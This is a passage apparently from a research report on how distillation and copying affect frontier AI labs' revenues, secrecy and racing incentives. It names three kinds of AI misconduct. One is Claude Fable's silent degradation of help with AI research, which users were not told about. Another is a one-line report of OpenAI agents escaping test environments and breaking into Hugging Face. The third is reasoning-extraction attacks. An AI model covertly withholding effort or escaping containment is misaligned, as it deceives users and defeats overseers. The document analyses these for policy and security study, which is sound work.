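Computing costs include both serving customers and training new models, but only the cost of serving customers is part of c in the condition. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.28 billion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It therefore kept about 85 cents of each dollar before training and other costs, which matches the headline figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

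Kahn puts computing for research and future models at a further $9.7 billion, but that figure probably covers computing for all purposes. If it were for research alone, computing would have cost $12.1 billion over the half-year and $6.5 billion in the first quarter, well above that quarter's revenue of $4.7 billion, yet Tully reports that revenue had already overtaken computing costs by then. If the total was $9.7 billion, as seems likely, Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on computing for research and training, and paid for it out of a margin of $13.9 billion.

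The rest went on salaries and other costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, despite an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash charges, it made a profit of $1.62 billion in the half-year. The net loss, which got more attention in newspapers, was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

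These accounts do not match each model's income with its own cost. The models that customers used in the spring of 2026 came largely from earlier research, and a year earlier Anthropic was spending only a quarter as much on computing. Those models probably repaid their cost easily. Anthropic must recover its current spending from models it has not yet sold, at whatever prices competitors then allow.

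In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). One cause was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The other was about $5 billion of computing bought at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic said such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Its adjusted margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%.

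### Long contracts and short leads

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it now uses. Reports of the total differ because journalists counted different contracts. Kahn found $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion and reported that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. Forlini (2026) reported up to $567 billion, and Parekh about $800 billion.

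The November amendment replaces all of these with $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) adds that about $213.8 billion of this is under contracts that Anthropic has a right to terminate or that won't start until some condition is met. The remaining $680 billion or so is harder to get out of. Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030.

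Anthropic has about $69.8 billion falling due in the 12 months from 30 September 2026. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so its revenue has to grow to cover those payments, even before staff costs. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which is enough to survive a bad year but not many of them.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had yet to provide. Anthropic therefore needs a succession of leads, each lasting months, to pay for contracts that run for years.

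In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might have to cut its prices. It also said that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened protection for its weights, and that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If rivals keep working, a month's delay costs the developer in the example $0.8 billion, even if no one ever tries to steal the weights.

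### How fast prices fall

Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. Without these reductions, revenue would have been $17.6 billion, so customers paid about 3.4% less for the same use. The price of a given level of capability probably fell faster, since some of the cuts were on models better than the ones they replaced.

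Customers who do not need the newest model can save a lot by switching to an open one. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched or beat leading closed models on long programming tasks at about a sixth of the price. Since open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, depending on the test, this suggests that the price of a given ability drops by about five-sixths within a year of its first appearance. This estimate is rough because it uses one model's price and relies on benchmarks that may overstate the open model's ability.

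Such a fall in price cuts the margin even more sharply. A seller with Anthropic's costs spends 15 cents on computing for each dollar of sales and keeps 85. If it had to match an open model at a sixth of the price, it would collect 17 cents for the same work and keep less than 2. The developer in the example keeps a fifth of its old margin after copies arrive. To do the same with unchanged use, this seller could cut its price only to 32 cents, about twice the price of the open model.

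The seller can do better than this if lower prices increase use, or if its own serving costs fall. Some customers will also keep paying extra for a model that fails less often. But by this arithmetic, a developer with an 85% margin can still be vulnerable. Its margin is high because few others can yet do the same work, and it would shrink quickly if others could.

### A forecast of training costs

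Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher in Japan, expects the cost of a frontier training run to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. The range follows from three assumptions. Developers use 2.5 times as much computing each year. The cost of a given amount of computing falls by 25% a year if memory chips return to normal prices from 2028, and by only 10% a year if the present shortage continues. Over four years this gives

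1.5 × 2.5⁴ × 0.75⁴ ≈ $18.5 billion, or 1.5 × 2.5⁴ × 0.9⁴ ≈ $38.4 billion.

Over the same period, Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous generation of frontier models to fall from tens of millions of dollars towards $5 million. A frontier run now costs about 40 times as much as matching the previous generation, and by 2030 it would cost several thousand times as much.

The forecast is sensitive to its assumptions. If developers only doubled their computing each year, the lower figure for 2030 would be $7.6 billion instead of $18.5 billion. The cheap route also starts from an open model that somebody else pre-trained, then adds distillation and reinforcement learning. If companies stopped publishing strong models, a copier would have to pay for pre-training too. The copier's $5 million buys last year's ability, which is worth less to customers than this year's.

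Even on the lower path, training costs would grow by nearly 1.9 times a year. If developers' lead stayed the same, the margin earned over a model's life would have to grow as fast. Anthropic's revenue has so far grown much faster. Even at the third quarter's slower pace, it would more than quadruple in a year, but Anthropic expects growth to decline.

### The case that copying will starve investment

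Copying could reduce investment because a developer that has to recover billions competes with copiers that have to recover only millions, and the copiers can make money at prices that would ruin the developer. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

Matsuoka thinks this leaves a closed developer two ways to survive. It can sell to the minority of customers who need the best model and will pay a high price for it, or it can enter the mass market and accept low margins while running its models mostly on computers owned by others. Either could support a profitable company, but perhaps not one that has committed to $895 billion of computing. Matsuoka worries that investors are financing the industry as if the whole market would pay frontier prices.

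Seeds offer some evidence that copying reduces investment, since breeders released many more varieties of self-pollinating crops once patents let them forbid farmers from replanting saved seed. Replanting is more like copying stolen or published weights than distilling a model.

Copying would probably hurt smaller developers first. Anthropic already has revenue to spend on its next model, but a new company has to persuade investors that it will earn money before copies appear. If investors turn it down, outsiders don't learn which model it would have built.

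### What a copier does not get

Those who doubt that copying reduces investment point out that investors are still funding frontier developers. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, implied at most $74 billion, even at the top of the price range and with the banks taking all the extra shares on offer. Investors therefore put in more than Anthropic had sought, nine months after it publicly accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models.

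They also argue that customers pay mainly for the newest model, and a copier can offer only something like the last one. Anthropic's slower third quarter fits this argument. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames it partly on Anthropic's models having fallen behind in practical quality, especially compared with OpenAI's, while noting that some people blame the season instead. If quality was the cause, customers noticed within one quarter. Being ahead is then very valuable, but a developer that falls behind loses income quickly, whether or not anyone has copied its models.

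Rolfes (2026) replies differently in *Anthropic*, a research note for investors by the data company PitchBook. Rolfes expects a lead on benchmarks to fade in six to 12 months but thinks customers' switching costs will last, because an open model does not copy the work of fitting a supplier's products into a business. According to Tully, Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

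It is hard to fully accept both replies. If customers leave as soon as a rival offers a better model, their switching costs are low, and a cheap copy could tempt them too. The growth in Anthropic's large accounts does not settle this, since most of those customers arrived within the past year and have had little time to consider leaving. Rolfes's view is more plausible for a bank that has built its software around one supplier than for a programmer who can choose a different model from a menu.

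The most convincing reply is that a company with a copied model still needs computing capacity to run it. Running a large model mostly means moving its weights out of memory again and again, so Matsuoka measures cost by the amount of data moved. Matsuoka estimates that a company buying new chips in 2026 pays about 17.4 cents per petabyte (a million gigabytes), while a company whose older chips have already paid for themselves pays 5.4 cents. The ratio between the two falls to 1.9 in 2027, then rises again to three or more as the next set of chips pays for itself.

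This protects whoever owns the chips, and until now Anthropic has rarely owned the chips it uses. It spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings in the first half of 2026 and rented the rest. Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases on Google's chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion of contracts with Google's cloud business. Google also sells its own Gemini models, which compete with Claude, so its position resembles that of the bottleneck owner Teece describes.

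Anthropic plans to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centres that other companies run for it. It expects this capacity to replace the expensive computing it now buys at short notice. If the plan works, it would lose less of its income to copying, because it would earn money from the machines as well as from the model. But it would also have even more money tied up in equipment that has to be kept in use.

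The owners of complements can also fund models. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and they profit when its customers use more computing, even if competition from copies has pushed down the price of Claude. That gives them a reason to keep funding training after it stops being profitable on its own. This investment would be narrower, since cloud companies would have little interest in a model that ran cheaply on other people's computers.

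### Why rising spending does not settle it

High spending is good evidence that copying has not yet made frontier models a hopeless investment. Copying could still be doing harm, though, because demand has been growing very fast and may be keeping spending high despite it.

Suppose demand for the model in the example doubles while copiers cut the lead from nine months to five. The developer now earns $12.8 billion over the model's life, up from $9.6 billion in the smaller market with the longer lead. It can afford a more expensive model, so its spending rises. But with a nine-month lead it would have earned $19.2 billion. Copying has stopped every project that costs between $12.8 billion and $19.2 billion, even though the company's accounts show growth.

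The shortage of computing power also makes the effect harder to see. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, yet it was paying extra for computing power at short notice. A developer in that position is short of chips rather than money. Copying could take a large part of its expected profit without changing how much it trains, because it would still buy all the chips it could get. The effect would appear later, when chips become easier to buy and developers have to decide whether another large training run is worth the price.

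Much of the spending does not pay for new models. The $895 billion covers computing both to train models and to serve customers, and Anthropic has not said how it will divide the money between them. Developers could respond to copying by spending more on serving, which copiers also have to pay for, and less on research that anyone can learn from, where Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst. Total spending would then still rise while research spending fell.

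Investors may also be betting that copying will become harder. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If so, its next models may keep their lead longer than its last ones did, and people who bought shares in November could reasonably have counted on that. But the estimate doesn't measure the effect on distillers' models, and rivals can still learn from published research and open models.

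Some of the apparent harm to investment is a benefit to users. When copying cuts the lead from nine months to five and the developer trains the $6 billion model anyway, the $3.2 billion it loses goes mostly to customers, who pay less and use more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing to run them. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he responded to accusations that Anthropic wanted such models banned to protect its business by denying that it had ever asked for a ban. A full account would subtract the benefit to users from the value of the models that go untrained because of copying, but there is no good estimate of either.

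Moscona's comparison of two groups of crops suggests a way to find the second number. The closest equivalent in AI would compare skills that distillers can copy easily, such as solving problems with short, checkable answers, with skills that are harder to learn from a model's answers, such as completing long tasks. If copying holds back investment, better defences against distillation should lead developers to shift research towards the easily copied skills. The test would need spending figures by skill, which frontier labs do not publish, and it could mislead if customers' demand for those skills changed at the same time.

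## Secrecy: guarded weights, hidden reasoning and withheld models

Frontier labs keep the weights of their hosted models secret, just as hybrid corn companies keep their parent lines secret. The labs now also hide their models' reasoning traces and training methods, and sometimes hold back the model itself.

| What the lab keeps secret | What a copier loses | What a copier can still do |
|---|---|---|
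| Weights | An exact duplicate of the model | Distil the model from its answers |
| Reasoning traces | The best text for training a student | Train on answers and summaries |
| Training methods | Shortcuts in building its own model | Rediscover them, or hire people who know them |
| The whole model | Any answers to learn from | Steal the weights, or wait for a release |

### Guarding the weights

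A thief with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the owner's restrictions. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for weights, each matched to a kind of attacker. A lab at Level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Level 5 should stop a leading state that has made this theft a top priority. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the RAND study, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

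Companies do not publish the security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops, though labs would probably come to keep them only in data centres. Level 5 would take years to reach because a company has to plan for it when it designs its buildings and orders its hardware. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach it, partly because AI models will increasingly help attackers who have little money.

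### Splitting the weights

Long and colleagues propose a scheme for models trained by many strangers in which there is no complete file to steal. Each participant holds one stage of the model and passes its results to whoever holds the next. Neighbouring holders regularly scramble their pieces in ways that cancel out, leaving the model's output unchanged.

Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The first holder picks a random number, say 2, and doubles the 6 to 12, while the neighbour halves the 5 to 2.5. The model still multiplies by 30, and both holders discard the 2. Next time they pick 3, and the stages become 36 and about 0.83. An attacker who copied the 12 before this second change and the 0.83 after it has a model that multiplies by 10 instead of 30. Real stages contain large tables of numbers, so guessing the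 missing correction is impractical.

Long and colleagues scrambled two small models 10,000 times with almost no effect on their predictions. Scrambling every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3% and used 10% more memory.

An attacker can keep leaving and rejoining under new names, hoping to collect every stage before the next scrambling makes the pieces useless. The chance of success is roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

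where T is the number of scramblings, p is the attacker's share of the computers, R is the number of computers holding each stage, and S is the number of stages. With ten stages, five computers on each and a 1% share, the chance over a year of scrambling every 30 seconds is about 0.6%. With a 2% share, the attacker would probably succeed within about two months. The scheme therefore needs a very large pool of computers, or some way to stop one person from joining under many names.

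If it works, participants could share the model's income, because nobody could run the model without them. Customers would still see its answers and could use them to distill it. The tests used models with around a billion weights or fewer, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much their models' reasoning traces help someone copy the models. Anthropic trained one student model on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. The model trained on full traces scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

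OpenAI ran a similar experiment with programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, described in its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026). OpenAI gave one copy of a model summaries and another copy full traces, added a little reinforcement learning, and tested both on cybersecurity. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

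| Test | Reasoning allowed | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

Training on full reasoning traces helped when the student model could reason at length, but the student trained on summaries did better when its reasoning had to be short. OpenAI concluded that hiding traces limits how far a model's abilities spread. It plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures.

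Reasoning is awkward to hide because the model needs it again later in the conversation. The company sends it to the customer encrypted, the customer's program returns it with the next message, and the company decrypts it for the model to read. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to print its decrypted reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation.

Distillers used a related trick on OpenAI, copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking the model to write it out in plain text. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) dates the first activity to 1 July. OpenAI saw 16,000 attempts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, but has not said how many worked. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it shut the campaign down on 28 July.

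OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September) says that the operators did not break the encryption or get into stored conversations. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot, but published no evidence for this and told CyberScoop that it was withholding details for security reasons.

GPT-6.2 ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if anything earlier changes. Other models check requests for attempts to extract reasoning. They also check for leaks in answers and in what the model sends to outside tools, where reasoning could slip out unnoticed. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

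Honest customers bear some of the burden. Many programs shorten old messages to save money, but doing so now discards the reasoning that followed, so the model has to think again. This costs more and can make its answers worse. Anthropic wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000, but it charges for blocked requests, so a service that sends a million requests a day could pay for several hundred wrongly blocked ones. OpenAI's November account gives no error rate.

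Anthropic also lost sales by turning distillers away. It put the lost business at trillions of tokens, and each trillion is worth $15 million at the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier. Some distillers have moved to other suppliers. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot did so after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

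### Altering answers so that they teach less

A lab could also show its model's reasoning but change it so that student models learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by adjusting the teacher model's word choices as it generates text. If the teacher gives one possible next word a 50% probability and another 45%, but the first would help a stand-in student more, the method makes the second more likely to be chosen. Students trained on the resulting traces did significantly worse than students of an equally accurate teacher using normal sampling.

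The method can make the reasoning much harder to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the trace switches language partway through or contains meaningless fragments, although the final answer is correct. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) finds that stronger protection often notably lowers the teacher's own accuracy.

Newer methods avoid the loss of accuracy by rewriting the trace after the model has finished its work. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that passages in which a model talks to itself give the reader little information but have an outsized effect on a student model's training, because they are hard for it to predict. A lab could therefore rewrite those passages and keep most of the information a person needs. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting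 Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, also change the trace after the model has written it.

Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, try to make the alterations hard to detect. This would keep distillers from filtering them out, but paying customers would also be unable to tell altered reasoning from the original.

Copiers can adapt to all of these defences. Training a student model mainly on the most useful examples recovers much of the ability that a defence seemed to protect. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct hidden reasoning traces from a teacher model's answers and summaries. Student models trained on these reconstructions did better in mathematics, science and programming than those trained on the answers and summaries alone. Hiding or altering traces therefore makes distillation more expensive and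 less effective, but probably will not end it.

### Keeping methods unpublished

In July 2026 RAND extended its security levels from weights to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal them. A lab can keep weights in a few guarded places, but an insight can leak in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The report's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Against the most capable states, a lab might need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on remote work and travel.

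An employee can get round ordinary security. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets concerning the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a notes program on a work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Stronger protection for model weights would not have prevented this, because the stolen material concerned chips and software.

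Labs also publish less than they used to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by university researchers, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing. The 2025 edition asked new questions and covered new companies, so the drop overstates the change in behaviour. IBM, a developer of open models, scored 95.

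This secrecy slows copiers, but it also slows everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves built on a published design, the transformer.

### Keeping the model itself back

Nobody outside a company can distil a model that only its own staff use. The company then has to earn its return by using the model in its research and products.

Copying makes it cheaper for a developer to delay releasing a model. The developer in the earlier example earns $1 billion a month while it is ahead and $0.2 billion a month after copies arrive. If copies take five months, it earns $6.4 billion over a 12-month selling life. If it keeps the model to itself for the first three of those months, it still gets a five-month lead, because distillers cannot start until the release. It then has four months at the lower margin and earns $5.8 billion in total. The delay costs $0.6 billion, compared with $3 billion if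 there were no copying. Holding the model back is therefore profitable if three months of exclusive use are worth more than $0.6 billion to the company's own work. The delay would cost more if a competitor independently reached the same ability in the meantime.

The restricted releases of 2026 had a different stated motive, to prevent misuse in cyberattacks. *Behold Mythos!* recounts that from early April Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected customers. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

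Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

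There is no good reason to doubt the stated motive, since OpenAI objected to the arrangement and Anthropic lost sales. But restricting access also kept distillers out. For two months only selected partners had Mythos Preview, so a copier would have needed access through one of them.

Anthropic's treatment of AI research was harder to separate from competition. In the document it published with Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and it expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) grants that secrecy makes a restriction harder to get round, because attackers cannot tell which attempts have failed. It objects that users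 cannot report mistakes they do not know about, and that safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, were already hesitant to use the model. By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had made the restriction visible.

### Checking what a lab keeps secret

Hiding the reasoning of AI agents makes it harder for customers to supervise them. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning and need it, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Summaries help, but a customer cannot check whether a summary left out an important step. Outside researchers can still study the traces of open-weight models, though these models may not behave like the best closed ones.

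The labs reply that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. Anthropic says that Zhipu, now called Z.AI, distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models. OpenAI's experiment gives this argument some support, since students trained on permitted defensive work got better at exploiting software flaws when they had full traces. The argument is weaker as a reason to hide a model's reasoning about a spreadsheet, where the lab's main interest is probably commercial, and it does not explain why trusted researchers should be refused access.

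Outside evaluators can restore some of the scrutiny that secrecy prevents. In 2025 OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read GPT-5's hidden reasoning before the model's release. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Evaluators who work inside a company with an employee's access can go further, by examining models that the public never uses and checking whether the company's safeguards work as described. This gives competitors nothing to train on. But the company decides whom to admit and usually keeps some power to remove confidential details, so readers have to trust the conclusions without seeing the evidence.

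An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for American officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. These reviews do not cover models that a company never releases.

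## How copying affects the race between labs

Frontier labs compete to have the best model. A lab that expects others to copy its model earns less from being first, so it has less reason to hurry. But copying also shortens the time in which a model earns money, helps trailing labs catch up and makes it more tempting to keep a new model in-house. Each of these can push a lab to move faster or take less care. Several economic models cover some of these effects, but there are no good measurements of their size.

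### A smaller prize for finishing first

Economists have studied contests of this kind as patent races since the late 1970s. In a simple version, two labs are trying to finish the same model. Each chooses a speed λ, its chance of finishing in any month, and pays kλ²/2 a month for research, so going twice as fast costs four times as much. The first to finish collects W and the other collects L. If each lab raises its speed until going any faster would cost more than it gains, both settle on

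λ = 2(W − L) / 3k

How fast labs race depends on the difference between the payoff from winning, W, and the payoff from losing, L. An imitator lowers W, and if the imitator is the losing lab, L also rises.

The developer in the earlier example collects $9.6 billion above its serving costs with a nine-month lead and $6.4 billion with a five-month lead. Suppose that with the nine-month lead, one of the two labs finishes after 12 months on average.

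| Who copies the winner | Winner collects | Loser collects | Average time until one lab finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, after nine months | $9.6 billion | Nothing | 12 months |
| Outsiders, after five months | $6.4 billion | Nothing | 18 months |
| The losing lab, after five months | $6.4 billion | $1 billion | 21 months |

American labs that race one another while Chinese developers copy them resemble the case in the second row. xAI, which partly distilled OpenAI's technology, is closer to the case in the third.

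Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's income. Three labs each decide how much of their computing to spend on making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. In the baseline, the labs take 18 months to get from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that beats human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. If they all moved at the single speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

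Perfect copying would slow the three labs to the pace they would choose together, even without an agreement. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the other labs' models, so each would weigh all of the danger its work adds instead of a third of it.

Distillation is far from perfect copying because it takes months and doesn't capture research that a lab keeps private. Gan notes that delays and private research each restore part of the race. In a halfway case, which may be closer to reality, arriving early would matter half as much to who wins the prize, the labs would take 29.4 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. Copying probably does slow the labs and lower the risk, but nobody knows by how much. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are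 not estimates of the real danger.

Copying could also add competitors. In Gan's baseline, two labs take 27.7 months and four take 14.6, because each extra rival gives a lab another competitor to take the prize from. A company that used distillation to catch up cheaply and then tried to win would speed up the race, but one that could only follow would not.

### When a shorter lead brings the next release forward

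A patent race ends when somebody wins, but labs sell one model after another and have to decide how often to replace them. Suppose the developer in the example can release a new model whenever it likes and sells each one for at most 12 months. As before, it earns $1 billion a month while it is ahead and $0.2 billion a month after copies arrive. The table gives the release interval that earns the most per month.

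| Cost of each new model | Nine-month lead | Five-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Every 9 months | Every 5 months |
| $6 billion | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |

A new model earns its developer an extra $0.8 billion in margin for each month before copies arrive, or $4 billion over a five-month lead. If a replacement costs $3 billion, the developer releases it as soon as the old model is copied, so faster copying leads to faster releases. If it costs $6 billion, the developer does better to keep selling the old model at the lower margin. Faster copying should therefore speed up small updates and slow down large training runs.

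Release dates are weak evidence for either effect. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab whose rival has just released a better model has reason to respond whether or not anyone is copying. Frequent releases also give companies such as MiniMax a steady supply of better models to copy.

### Less room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the gap between competitors affects the care they take. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's caution is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where the enmity e measures how much it minds losing.

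Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can win only by cutting its own caution below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays out as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
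|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 40% |

Halving the lead from 0.30 to 0.15 halves the leader's caution. With less ability to spare, the leader has to be less cautious to deter the follower from entering the race.

In the 2013 paper, abilities are fixed and nobody imitates, so applying its model to distillation is an inference. Distillation should reduce Δ by bringing followers closer. It may also reduce e, since a team that can copy the winner loses less by coming second, and the last row of the table shows that an equal fall in both leaves caution unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology to reduce enmity, but distillation through thousands of fake accounts does little to build trust. Between American and Chinese labs, copying has probably narrowed the gap in ability more than it has reduced enmity.

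In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave the same way, easy copying could make those that are behind more careful by giving them another way to catch up. But an idealised game is weak evidence about companies, and a distilled model may lack the safeguards of the model it was trained to imitate.

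Competition can strengthen some kinds of caution. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms, such as travel agencies, that build competing services on one supplier's AI model. The firms spend more on preventing ordinary errors than would maximise their joint profit, because customers can switch to a competitor. The supplier may spend too little, because the firms get part of the benefit. The results do not cover catastrophic risks.

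### Using the best model in private

Faster copying makes it much cheaper for a lab to hold a new model back for a few months, as in the earlier example. The lab can use the model during those months to speed up its own research, and this advantage grows as AI does more of that research.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which each firm's private abilities become visible, and start to produce profit and risk, only after a delay. The delay in profit fits commercial labs, though it leaves out what a private model adds to research. The delay in risk looks too optimistic after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face.

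Secrecy also keeps rivals from knowing how far behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. But a lab that has tested its private model does know its own. When teams know only their own abilities, secrecy is safer than openness if enmity is at its highest, but can be more dangerous if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

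### What the labs say and do

People at frontier AI companies link the pace of their work to competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of these companies, asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that commercial incentives could make the dangers more acute, and that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage. These statements are good evidence that competition affects speed, but they don't show how much of that competition comes from copiers and how much from labs that would have caught up on their own.

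Labs sometimes give up part of a lead. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

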